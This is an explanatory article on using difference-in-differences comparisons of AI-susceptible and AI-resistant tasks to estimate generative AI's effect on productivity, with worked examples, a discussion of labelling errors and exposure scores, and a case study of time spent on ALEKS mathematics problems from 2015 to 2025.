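# Measuring generative AI's effect on productivity by comparing tasks AI can do with tasks it cannot

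## How the comparison works

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images on request. Since its best-known example, the chatbot ChatGPT, was released to the public on 30 November 2022, researchers have tried to measure how such tools affect the speed and volume of human work. Some studies do this without observing who uses AI. The researchers sort tasks into those that the AI tools of the time could do entirely or mostly (AI-susceptible tasks) and those for which the tools gave little or no help (AI-resistant tasks). They then compare how the two kinds changed after ChatGPT's release. This statistical method is called difference-in-differences. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace it to the 1840s and describe it as the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences.

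The quantity of interest is labour productivity. In the *Office of Productivity and Technology* part of its handbook, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics defines this as real output (the quantity of goods and services produced) divided by hours worked. The ratio is informative only if the output stays comparable. A translator who produces twice as many pages, half of them unusable, has not become twice as productive. In an older chapter, *Industry Productivity Measures*, the Bureau cautioned that its techniques may not fully account for changes in quality. Schreyer (2001), which presents the productivity manual of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists quality adjustment among the key issues. The working definition is therefore output of a given quality per hour of work.

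Many things can raise that figure. The Bureau's list includes better skills, better management, larger scale, more equipment and new technology. A rise in output per hour after November 2022 is therefore not by itself evidence about AI.

### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

Comparing the output of people who use AI with that of people who do not fails to isolate AI's effect, because the two groups already differed before the tool existed. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025) draws on a survey of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, linked to official registers. ChatGPT's users were younger and less experienced than non-users, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work, and users had earned slightly more before it arrived, after accounting for their shorter tenure. In *Generative AI and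 the Reallocation of Time* (2026), education, working hours, motivation and occupation are all correlated with adoption. If motivated, well-educated people adopt the tool first, some of the difference in output between users and non-users comes from their motivation rather than from AI.

Following the same users over time removes the effect of their permanent traits, but not of changes that coincide with the decision to adopt. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) faced this problem in a study at Microsoft, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*. They compared 89 organisations that had started using Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for computer-security staff, with 88 similar organisations that had not. By the third month, adopters' time to resolve a security incident had fallen by 30% relative to the comparison group. The researchers did not treat this as proof that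 Copilot caused the fall, because a security team might buy it when its budget has just grown, and the same budget could pay for extra analysts, other software and training. They also thought it likely that the organisations with most to gain were the ones that bought Copilot, in which case the figure would overstate the benefit to others.

Comparing everyone's work before and after the release, regardless of who uses AI, doesn't isolate AI's effect either. The difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed in that period, such as a new cohort of students, a redesigned website or a different mix of customers.

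Sorting tasks avoids the first difficulty because a task's group depends on the nature of the task, not on the worker's choices. Often the same people do both kinds of task. Some studies of people use a similar approach. For example, *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) relies on how exposed households were before ChatGPT arrived, because their later use is self-selected. The tasks AI cannot do address the second difficulty because they reflect the other changes of the period.

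The comparison also needs a date. ChatGPT's release is suitable because it was sudden and public. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a discontinuous shift in access. Suddenness also matters because the method assumes no anticipation, meaning that nobody changed their behaviour before the date because they expected the release. If people had, the "before" figures would already contain part of the effect.

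### A worked example

Suppose students on a mathematics website solve word problems and graph problems. Students can paste the word problems into a chatbot, so these are AI-susceptible. The graph problems require dragging points and lines on the screen, so they are AI-resistant.

| | Minutes before | Minutes after | Change in minutes | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems (susceptible) | 10 | 7 | −3 | 0.70 |
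| Graph problems (resistant) | 12 | 11.4 | −0.6 | 0.95 |
| Susceptible compared with resistant | | | −2.4 | 0.737 |

Comparing only word problems before and after the release would give an AI effect of 3 minutes. Comparing the two kinds of problem after the release would give 4.4 minutes, although word problems were already 2 minutes quicker before it. The double difference uses all four times. Graph problems became 0.6 minutes quicker, presumably for reasons unrelated to AI, so word problems would presumably have become 0.6 minutes quicker even without AI. Subtracting that from the 3 minutes leaves 2.4 minutes, which is 24% of the starting time of 10 minutes.

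The last column of the table leads to a different percentage. Graph problems took 95% of their old time, and word problems took 70% of theirs. Dividing 0.70 by 0.95 gives 0.737, a fall of 26.3%. Fisher and Ciani (2014), in *Dif-in-dif estimators of multiplicative treatment effects*, call this quantity a ratio of ratios. They also warn against the shortcut of subtracting one percentage change from the other, which here would give 30 − 5 = 25 and match neither answer.

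### Minutes or percentages

The 24% and 26.3% estimates differ because they use different assumptions about what would have happened without AI and different bases for the percentage. Under the additive assumption, the time for word problems would have fallen by the same 0.6 minutes as for graph problems, to 9.4 minutes. The observed 7 minutes is 2.4 minutes less, which is 24% of the original 10 minutes. Under the proportional assumption, the time would have fallen by the same 5% as for graph problems, to 9.5 minutes. The observed time is 2.5 minutes less, which is 26.3% of 9.5 minutes.

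The proportional view is usually more natural for time spent on tasks. Bono and colleagues illustrate this with two organisations, one that takes 10 units of time to resolve an incident and one that takes 100. If incidents become harder for everyone and the first organisation's time rises to 12, one would expect the second's to rise to 120, whereas under the additive view it would rise to 102.

Logarithms build the proportional view into the calculation. The difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the numbers, so a fall from 10 to 7 counts the same as a fall from 100 to 70. In natural logarithms, word problems change by −0.357 and graph problems by −0.051, and the double difference is −0.305. Raising *e*, the base of natural logarithms, to that power turns it back into the ratio 0.737, and so into the 26.3%. (Reading −0.305 directly as "30.5%" is a common slip. It does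 little harm when effects are small.)

When the starting times are close, such as 10 and 12 minutes, the choice of scale hardly matters. When they are far apart, it can reverse the conclusion, as McConnell (2024) shows with simulations and published studies in *Can't See the Forest for the Logs*. Suppose the time for word problems falls from 5 minutes to 4, and the time for graph problems falls from 20 to 17. In minutes, the drop is 1 for word problems and 3 for graph problems, so AI seems to have slowed word problems down by 2 minutes. In proportions, the drop is 20% for word problems and 15% for graph problems, so AI seems to have sped word problems up by about 6%.

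Barkowski (2021), in *Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences*, notes that if two groups would have moved in parallel on one scale, they would not have done so on the other, except in special cases, so a researcher cannot simply assume both. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that the assumption holds under any rescaling only if units were assigned to groups at random or as good as at random, the distribution of outcomes without treatment would have stayed the same over time, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. Word problems are not a random sample of mathematics problems, and the measured times drift, so a study of this kind has to justify its choice of scale, which many studies do not do. Fisher and Ciani found 16 difference-in-differences papers with logged outcomes in a leading economics journal, of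 which 5 gave an explicit reason for using logs.

Most studies average the logarithms of individual times, which differs from taking the logarithm of the average time. Suppose every student begins at 10 minutes per word problem, and that after the release half of them still take 10 while the other half, using a chatbot, take 4. The average is 7 minutes, as before, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 6.3 minutes. The comparison then gives a fall of about 33%, rather than the 26.3% it gives with average times. Fisher and Ciani point out that when outcomes are logged, a change in the spread can look like a change in the mean, and a tool that only some people use will change the spread. Productivity depends on total hours, and therefore on the mean. Both they and McConnell recommend Poisson pseudo-maximum likelihood, an estimator that still measures proportional changes but uses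 unlogged times.

### The regression

Real studies have hundreds of tasks and many periods, so researchers replace the hand calculation with a regression. For task *j* in period *t*, its general form is

log Tⱼₜ = αⱼ + δₜ + β (Sⱼ × Aₜ) + εⱼₜ

where T is the time to solve, S is 1 for a susceptible task and 0 for a resistant one, and A is 1 after the release and 0 before it.

The task fixed effect αⱼ is a separate constant for each task. It removes everything about the task that stays the same throughout, such as its length, difficulty and format, so graph problems don't have to start out as quick as word problems. The period fixed effect δₜ is a constant for each period. It removes anything that affected all tasks in the same proportion at that time, such as the season, a faster website or a weaker cohort. The coefficient β is the extra change in susceptible tasks after the release, and the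 error εⱼₜ is the remaining noise. If something else changed over time for only one kind of task, such as a new lesson on word problems that began in early 2023, neither fixed effect would remove it and β would include its effect.

In the invented example, the constants for word and graph problems are the logarithms of 10 and 12, δ is −0.051 after the release, and β is −0.305, which matches the number found by hand. Baker and colleagues show that the regression and the four averages give the same estimate whenever there are two groups, two periods and the same tasks in both periods. The regression also provides a convenient measure of uncertainty, which researchers typically compute by treating repeated measurements of the same task as related.

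The same equation can be used for other units and outcomes. Chen and colleagues apply it to occupations, using monthly data on earnings and unemployment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to mathematics topics on the learning platform ALEKS and replaces the on-off term with an effect that grows each quarter.

### Estimates for each period

A single β squeezes the whole history after the release into one number. An event study gives each period its own:

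log Tⱼₜ = αⱼ + δₜ + Σₖ βₖ (Sⱼ × Pₖₜ) + εⱼₜ

Here P is 1 when period *t* is period *k*, and the sum leaves out the last period before the release, which serves as the baseline. Each βₖ is then a double difference between period *k* and the baseline. The values after the release show how the effect builds up. The values before it should be near zero if the two kinds of task were already moving together, so they provide a partial check on the method.

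The two equations can give different estimates from the same data. The single β compares the period after the release with the average of all earlier periods, while the event study compares it with only the last period before the release. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with the effect on adult deaths of the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. The event-study estimates average −0.70 deaths per 100,000, while the single coefficient is −2.53.

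### The effect of availability

None of these equations includes a variable for AI use. They therefore estimate the average effect of AI being available, across people who use it constantly, people who tried it once and people who never opened it. Economists call this an intention-to-treat effect, a term from medical trials. Chen and colleagues interpret their estimates this way because adoption after November 2022 was gradual and uneven.

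The effect of having AI available is usually smaller than the effect of using it. Suppose all students start at the same speed, and a quarter of them begin using a chatbot for word problems and save 60% of their time. If the rest work as before, average time falls by 15%. The average would also fall by 15% if every student saved 15%, so the estimate alone does not show how the savings are distributed. The estimate will also tend to grow as more people use the tool, even if the tool never improves.

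### What the argument assumes

A double difference is easy to compute from four averages, but interpreting it as AI's effect on productivity requires four assumptions.

1. Researchers can sort the tasks. Something about a task itself shows whether the AI tools of the time could do it, or largely do it, for the person working on it.
2. Without AI, the two kinds of task would have moved together, by the same proportion if the outcome is in logarithms and by the same amount if it is not. This is the parallel trends assumption. It concerns a world in which ChatGPT never appeared, so researchers can test it only indirectly.
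3. AI has no effect on the resistant tasks. Any change in them reflects the other events of the period, and nothing that AI did spills over into the comparison.
4. The outcome measures productivity. A fall in minutes, or a rise in the number of things produced, corresponds to more output of the same quality per hour of work.

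## What makes a task susceptible or resistant to AI

To make the comparison, researchers must first sort the tasks, and they use "susceptible" in at least four senses. It can mean that a model can produce an acceptable answer (capability), that a person can easily give the model the task and bring the answer back (transfer), that a company offers an AI tool made for that kind of task (support), or that people actually do the task with AI (use).

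A task can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A student at home can copy an ALEKS word problem into a chatbot and paste the answer back within seconds, so the problem meets both the capability and transfer conditions. In a supervised exam, the chatbot is just as capable, but the student cannot use it, so the same problem fails the transfer condition. ALEKS graph problems also fail it because there is no text to copy, even if a chatbot could work out where the line should go.

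A model may be unable to do a task well even when people can easily give it the information it needs. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 experiment, management consultants could give GPT-4 a whole business case, but it tended to get the case wrong. A coding assistant may also officially support only one of two programming languages even though its underlying model can write some code in both. And people may not use AI for a task that meets every other condition, because their employer forbids it or because they have never thought of trying.

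For a difference-in-differences study, the useful definition combines capability, transfer and support. Sorting tasks by whether people use AI for them works poorly, because researchers can observe use only after the release and because use depends on the personal choices that sorting by task was meant to remove. If people first try chatbots on tasks they were already getting faster at, researchers will attribute the whole improvement to AI.

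### Labelling by format

Rismanchian and colleagues sorted the ALEKS problems mainly by whether a student could easily transfer them to and from a chatbot. One researcher with experience in mathematics education read 100 randomly chosen items and sorted them into three categories. A susceptible item is a word problem that a student can copy into a chatbot, and whose solution the student can copy back, without losing information. A resistant item requires the student to interpret a displayed figure or manipulate a plot, which a text prompt cannot faithfully reproduce. Everything else, such as multi-step problems that mix text with interactive parts, was labeled "other" and excluded from the analysis. The team then gave a language model the content and format of each item and asked it to choose among the same three categories. The model matched the researcher on 86% of the 100 items, so the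 team used it to label the full pool. This produced 134 susceptible and 200 resistant topics for College Algebra.

Whether 86% is good depends on how easy it is to agree. As *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* points out, observers who classify at random still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes as the best-known correction for this, is

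κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. For ALEKS it is 0.79, so the model achieved 79% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

An agreement of 86% and a kappa of 0.79 imply a chance agreement of about one third, which is what two raters would get if they each spread items evenly over three categories. "Other" was therefore probably a large category, perhaps a third of the sample, and the study's results describe only the clear-cut problems on ALEKS. The sample is also small enough, at 100 items, that sampling error alone makes any agreement rate between about 78% and 92% plausible for the full pool.

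Kappa measures only whether two raters apply a rule the same way. Neither the researcher nor the model tested whether a chatbot could solve each word problem, or how much time it would save. If the rule misclassifies a problem, two raters who apply it correctly will agree on the wrong label.

Labels should also date from before the release, because otherwise AI can change them. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) rates each course by the share of the final grade that comes from unsupervised work, such as homework, papers and take-home exams. This share is a continuous measure of whether students can use AI, not of how well AI does the work. The study uses each course's 2019 grading scheme throughout, because courses later moved towards unsupervised assessment. If the labels had been updated every semester, the group of courses graded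 almost entirely on supervised work would have lost about two thirds of its observations per semester after 2022. However, old labels can become inaccurate. The shares in other years have an average correlation of 0.73 with those of 2019.

Some researchers classify whole websites as susceptible or resistant to AI. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, with similar resources that ChatGPT should not have affected. This method puts every question on a site in the same category, including questions that ChatGPT could not answer.

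### Exposure scores

Studies of occupations usually rely on exposure scores, which rate how much of a task or occupation a language model could do or speed up. The most influential scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They worked with O\*NET, a US government database that lists 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. Human annotators and an early version of GPT-4 separately applied three codes:

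- E0: a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality of the result.
- E1: ChatGPT or a similar plain interface could cut the time by at least half at the same quality.
- E2: the model alone could not do this, but additional software built on top of it could.

The researchers combined the codes into three scores. Alpha counts only E1 tasks, beta adds half of the E2 tasks, and zeta adds all of them. Across all tasks, the human ratings give averages of 15% for alpha, 31% for beta and 47% for zeta. The researchers describe the 50% threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

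Alpha is the natural choice for a study of ChatGPT's release because it concerns a tool that people actually had. But it is also the score on which the raters agreed least after correction for chance. Humans and GPT-4 gave the same answer about E1 for 80.8% of tasks, yet their ratings had a correlation of only 0.22. Raw agreement is high mostly because E1 is rare. Two raters who assigned it at random to 15% and 14% of tasks would agree about 75% of the time, mostly on tasks where neither assigned it. Kappa is therefore only about 0.23, far below the 0.79 for ALEKS, although the raw agreement rates are similar. For zeta, the raters agreed on 82.1% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.65. They largely agreed on which tasks language models might help with once someone had built the right software, but not on which tasks ChatGPT could already do in half the time.

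The annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, which Eloundou and colleagues list as a source of bias. Replacing people with models has its own problem, since GPT-4's codes changed with the wording of the instructions. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) used nine language models to rank 78 occupations, and elementary construction jobs ranked from 72nd to 78th depending on the model. Part of that variation comes from the small number of workers in some occupations.

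Another difficulty is that scoring an occupation by its share of exposed tasks ignores how long each task takes. By the method of Eloundou and colleagues, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including writing treatment plans and keeping records. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* that these tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's working time, which is the more relevant figure for productivity.

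The scores are also dated. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue that the scores' limitations have grown as researchers and policymakers have applied them further from the time and place they were made for. Their age matters less for a study of late 2022 and 2023, although the annotators already had GPT-4 in mind, a more capable model than the one behind the first ChatGPT.

### Exposure and actual use

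In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to make exposure scores less opaque by simulating the work. For each task, a language model plays a worker with a job title, an employer and some years of experience. The simulated worker describes the task, breaks it into steps and estimates how many minutes each step takes. It then receives an example of a chatbot's response to a relevant request and estimates the minutes saved on each step. The researchers run the simulation three times and use the median saving. In one example, a programmer saves 25 of the 45 minutes needed to draft an algorithm, but only 8 of the 25 minutes spent going through the design with colleagues.

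Simulating a task step by step exposes problems of transfer that a general rubric can miss. For restaurant hosts who take reservations, the estimated time saving was 80–100% under a conventional rubric but 0–25% in the simulation. A chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's systems can do little to update a waiting list. In the simulation, 46.6% of occupations could save more than 25% of the time on at least half of their tasks, compared with 68.7% under the rubric. Apart from a chatbot's inherent limits, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems.

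Wan and colleagues then compared their scores with published data on the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Of the 7,159 tasks with a predicted saving of at least 25%, 5,681 (79.4%) had little or no recorded use. Of the 2,017 tasks people did use Claude for, 1,478 (73.3%) had a predicted saving of at least 25%. The simulation predicted little benefit for the rest.

The 79.4% probably overstates how much potential is unused. People also use other chatbots, and "low use" here means less than 0.0025% of Claude's work-related traffic, so a task in a small occupation can count as low use even if everyone in the occupation does it with AI. The time savings are a language model's estimates rather than measured times. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter when a study sorts tasks by exposure and finds no effect. The tool may have been useless, or few people may have used it.

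Other comparisons have similar results. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), Eloundou and colleagues' scores have a correlation of 0.64 with Anthropic's measure of observed exposure across 756 occupation groups, so they account for about 41% of its variation. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) cautions that the score is not a record of workers completing tasks with AI.

Records of use have their own bias, because they depend on who has joined a platform. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) reports a correlation below 0.4 between measures based on chats and measures based on surveys. If many programmers start using a chatbot, programming will look more exposed even if the model has not become better at it.

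### What labelling errors do to the estimate

Any labelling rule will misclassify some tasks. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because random errors mix the two kinds of task and shrink the measured difference between them. Suppose AI cuts 3 minutes from every truly susceptible task, and nothing else changes. If 10% of the tasks labelled susceptible are really resistant, the average time in that group falls by 2.7 minutes. If 10% of the tasks labelled resistant are really susceptible, the average time in the comparison group falls by 0.3 minutes. The double difference is then 2.4 minutes instead of 3.

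Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, derive the general formula:

estimate = true effect × (1 − *a* − *b*)

Here *a* is the share of wrong labels in the susceptible group and *b* the share in the resistant group. Researchers can also use the formula to calculate a range for the true effect from an estimate. If they are confident that *a* and *b* add up to no more than 0.2, an estimate of 2.4 minutes implies a true effect between 2.4 and 3 minutes.

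The formula requires parallel trends between the two labelled groups and labelling errors that are unrelated to how the tasks' times would develop, with or without AI. Rismanchian and colleagues consider this plausible because their classifier used only the content and format of each item, which do not change over time. But a fixed feature can still predict a later trend. Suppose the classifier tends to mislabel long word problems with a small table as resistant. A chatbot may save more time on long problems than on short ones, and the errors would then be related to AI's effect.

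With errors of this kind, the estimate can shrink by more than the formula implies, or even change sign. Without the assumption of unrelated errors, the result of Denteh and Kédagni becomes

estimate = (1 − *a*) × *E*₁ − *b* × *E*₂

where *E*₁ is the effect on susceptible tasks with the correct label and *E*₂ is the effect on susceptible tasks that ended up in the resistant group. Suppose chatbots save 1 minute on the correctly labelled tasks and 6 minutes on the mislabelled ones, with *a* at 10% and *b* at 20%. The estimated saving is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 minutes. AI appears to have slowed the work down, although it saved time on every susceptible task.

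Denteh and Kédagni also simulated a bad case, in which the true effect is 3 and the units with the largest effects get the wrong label. With errors equally common in both directions, the average estimate was 2.13 when 5% of labels were wrong, 1.42 at 10%, 0.21 at 20% and −0.79 at 30%.

Labeling errors do less damage if resistant tasks are sometimes labeled susceptible but never the reverse. In that case, *b* is zero and the estimate can only shrink. In the simulations, it was still 2.09 when 20% of labels were wrong in this way. Keeping susceptible tasks out of the comparison group therefore matters most, and leaving out ambiguous items, as the ALEKS study did, helps.

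According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), ignoring labelling errors can bias later results even when more than 90% of labels are right. *Large Language Models* (2024) sets out an econometric framework for labels made by large language models and proposes a correction based on a small hand-labelled sample. The researcher calculates the model's error on each item in the sample, estimates how the errors vary with the other variables in the regression, and removes the resulting bias from the main estimate. The 100 hand-labelled ALEKS items could serve as this sample, although 14 disagreements are few for estimating how the errors vary. The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct.

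### The jagged frontier

Human labels can be wrong because the limits of a model's ability are hard to see. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* calls these limits "jagged" because tasks that seem equally difficult to a person can lie on opposite sides of them. Its experiment involved 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants and used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023.

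The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to one of two kinds of work, both meant to be realistic and similarly complex. One group of 385 had 18 tasks about developing a new shoe, from proposing ideas to drafting a press release. The other 373 had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews, and GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion even when given all the material. The researchers tested both kinds of work over several rounds until they were satisfied that GPT-4 could handle the shoe tasks but not the brand case.

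Each consultant first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality, scale of 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe tasks: seconds to reach the last one | 5,023 | 3,635 | 3,894 |
| Brand case: correct recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
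| Brand case: seconds taken | 2,260 | 1,853 | 1,571 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster on average and produced better results. On the brand case, they were wrong more often, and those given the introduction did worst. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent, even when they were incorrect.

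The brand case shows how a comparison of times can fail. A researcher who sorted tasks by capability would call it AI-resistant, yet consultants with GPT-4 also spent less time on it. Consultants who had GPT-4 but not the introduction took 72.4% as long as those without AI on the shoe tasks and 82.0% as long on the brand case. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.88, an apparent saving of 12% on the shoe tasks instead of the actual 28%. For consultants who also received the introduction, the figures were 77.5% and 69.5%, a ratio of about 1.12, so GPT-4 would seem to have made the shoe tasks take 12% longer.

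The experiment included only one task outside the model's abilities, and its designers built that task to defeat a 2023 model, so the experiment doesn't show how common such tasks are. Newer models may well solve it. The consultants were also unusually ready to use the tool, and 97.6% of those with access used it at least once. Still, the experiment gives a reason to sort tasks by whether people can hand them to a model, and not only by whether the model can do them well. People can still hand over a task that the model does badly, and finish sooner with a worse answer. A graph that students cannot paste into a chatbot is a more reliable comparison for as long as that obstacle remains.

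## A worked case: time spent on mathematics problems, 2015 to 2025

Rismanchian and colleagues relied on this kind of obstacle when they compared word problems with graph problems on ALEKS. Their data cover 3,197,803 interactions in mathematics courses from Grade 5 (ages 10 to 11) to College Algebra, between the third quarter of 2015 and the third quarter of 2025.

Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS, and the fifth has completed an internship there. They offer anonymised data on request. They did not observe AI use, because ALEKS records only what students do inside the platform. ALEKS added no AI tutoring, hints or solutions to its lessons after chatbots appeared, so any effect of AI must come from outside tools.

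### What ALEKS records

An ALEKS course consists of topics, each a type of problem with many interchangeable examples. *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, by three of the same authors (Matayoshi, Cosyn and Uzun), describes how students learn a topic. The student sees a worked example and is then given problems to solve. A correct answer earns one point, or two if it directly follows another correct answer, and a wrong answer loses one. The student masters the topic at five points, or at three if an initial test suggested that they might already know it. Three correct answers in a row earn five points (1 + 2 + 2). In a sample from before ChatGPT, students who reached the five-point threshold took 5.4 actions on average, including 1.3 wrong answers.

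A chatbot can therefore save time by shortening the work on each problem. It can also prevent wrong answers, so the student needs fewer problems to master the topic. Rismanchian and colleagues measure "learning time" per attempt but don't specify whether an attempt is a single problem or the whole sequence. Their estimates include both savings if an attempt is the whole sequence, but if it is a single problem, the total time students spent on a topic may have fallen by more than the estimates suggest.

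They also don't give the unit of time. If the unit is seconds, the average log times for both kinds of problem combined correspond to about 4.0 minutes in Grade 5, 3.9 in middle school, 4.6 in high school and 7.6 in college. Individual times vary widely. In college, a time one standard deviation above the average is 2.5 times as long.

The data are a small extract of what ALEKS holds. They contain 3.2 million records of students working on topics over ten years, while Matayoshi and colleagues had 58.9 million from three years. Some of the difference arises because the researchers left out every topic that is not clearly a word problem or a graph problem. They do not explain how they otherwise selected the records, which would matter if the mix of schools changed over the decade.

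### The ramp

The researchers averaged the log times for each topic in each quarter and fitted this equation separately for each age group:

average log Tⱼₜ = αⱼ + δₜ + β (Sⱼ × Rₜ) + εⱼₜ

This is the general regression, with topics as the tasks, quarters as the periods and R in place of the on-off term. R is 0 through the end of 2022, then rises by 1 each quarter, from 1 in the first quarter of 2023 to 11 in the third quarter of 2025. The effect therefore starts at zero and grows by β every quarter. The researchers chose this shape because people take up new technology gradually. They also gave more weight to topics and quarters with more attempts.

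For college, β is −0.0284. Since *e* to the power −0.0284 is 0.972, the time for word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, the change in the logarithm is

11 × (−0.0284) = −0.312

and *e* to the power −0.312 is 0.732, a fall of about 27%. Multiplying 2.8% by 11 would give 30.8%, which is too much, because each quarter's 2.8% comes off a time that has already shrunk.

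| Age group | Word topics / graph topics | β per quarter | Fitted change by the 11th quarter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | 115 / 38 | −0.0012 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | 324 / 193 | −0.0086 | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | 280 / 219 | −0.0341 | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | 134 / 200 | −0.0284 | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The researchers obtained the intervals by repeating the estimate on 500 random resamples of the topics. They also fitted the equation to individual attempts instead of quarterly averages, which gave nearly the same results (−27.2% for college and −31.1% for high school).

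These are relative changes, so the gap could come from students spending less time on word problems or more time on graph problems. Rismanchian and colleagues report that times on graph problems stayed stable in all age groups throughout the decade, which means the gap comes from less time spent on word problems. However, they don't give average times for graph problems. An earlier conference abstract on ALEKS data, *Evidence of Students Resorting to GenAI*, also reports minimal variation for problems that require graphing tools.

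When the time spent on graph problems is stable, it also matters less whether we measure changes in minutes or percentages, because either way we would expect that, without AI, word problems would have taken as long as they did before.

### What the 27% measures

The 27% for college is the fitted reduction at the end of the ramp, in the third quarter of 2025, not the average since ChatGPT's release. The average over the eleven quarters, taken on the log scale, equals the fitted reduction in the sixth quarter, which is 1 − exp(6 × −0.0284), or 15.7%. For high school, the same average is 18.5%, compared with 31.3% at the end.

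LA School Report wrote that high school students spent 31% less time on word problems "after ChatGPT's release", which sounds like an average over the whole period. The figure is for the end of the study, as FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* correctly reports. Estimating the total study time students saved between 2023 and 2025 requires the average, while describing the situation in late 2025 requires the end point.

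The average depends on the model. Rismanchian and colleagues also fitted a step model, in which the full effect appears right after the release and then stays constant. This is the ordinary before-and-after double difference, and it gives −10.0% for college and −13.9% for high school. If the gap had been zero before the release and had then followed the ramp, the step model would have given about −16% for college, assuming a similar number of attempts in each quarter. The smaller estimated effect suggests that the gap was smaller than the ramp implies in the early quarters and larger in the late ones.

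The ramp can miss this because its slope depends mostly on the last quarters. There are 30 quarters before the ramp and 11 on it. If every quarter has the same number of attempts, the first quarter on the ramp has almost no influence on β, and the eleventh has the most.

The 27% also refers to average log time, which is more sensitive to very short times than total time is. According to FutureEd, average time fell from about four minutes per word problem to less than three, and the researchers believe that some students who spend only seconds are pulling the average down. In an invented example, every word problem used to take four minutes, and 11.3% now take 15 seconds because students paste them into a chatbot, while the rest still take four minutes. Average log time falls by 0.113 × ln(240 ÷ 15) = 0.313, which appears in the regression as a 27% reduction, but total time falls by only 10.6%.

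A small group of heavy users is plausible. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers, in which 10% relied on chatbots for most or all of their schoolwork and another 44% used them for some of it. Rismanchian and colleagues also cite their own earlier study of 70 undergraduates, in which 20% relied heavily on chatbots for all the written assignments in a philosophy course. If the ALEKS savings are concentrated in a small group, total hours, which productivity depends on, could have fallen by much less than 27%. The Poisson method that Fisher and Ciani recommend would estimate the change in average time directly, but the ALEKS paper reports results only in logs.

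### The shape of the decline

To check how much the results depend on assuming a straight ramp, Rismanchian and colleagues fitted four shapes to the same data. Each formula below gives the gap in log time between word and graph problems, where *k* is the number of quarters since the release.

- Step: the gap is β in every quarter.
- Linear: the gap is β*k*.
- Quadratic: the gap is β₁*k* + β₂*k*², so the decline can speed up or slow down.
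- Logistic: the gap is β ÷ (1 + exp(−(*k* − 6)/2)), an S-curve that starts slowly, is steepest in the sixth quarter and then levels off.

They compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better, and analysts usually treat a difference of more than about 10 as strong evidence for the model with the lower value.

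| Shape | College, change by 11th quarter | College AIC | High school, change by 11th quarter | High school AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | −10.0% | −8,556 | −13.9% | −7,100 |
| Linear | −26.9% | −9,087 | −31.3% | −7,564 |
| Logistic | −27.1% | −9,142 | −30.4% | −7,587 |
| Quadratic | −42.2% | −9,290 | −41.7% | −7,643 |

The step model fits much worse than the others, so the effect built up over time. The quadratic model fits best, with an AIC 203 points below the linear model's for college and 79 points below for high school. These gaps are probably too large, since the AIC treats a topic's times in successive quarters as unrelated. The researchers still chose the linear model for their main results because its single slope is easy to interpret, its estimates are more conservative, and they would expect a steady decline as more students take up AI.

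The researchers object to the quadratic mainly because they find its path implausible for an effect of AI adoption. For college, β₁ is +0.0261 and β₂ is −0.0069, so in the fitted curve word problems first become slower relative to graph problems for about two quarters. The gap then returns to zero shortly before the fourth quarter and keeps falling at an increasing rate. They suspect that the curve reflects an older trend, because word problems had already been getting slightly slower relative to graph problems before ChatGPT.

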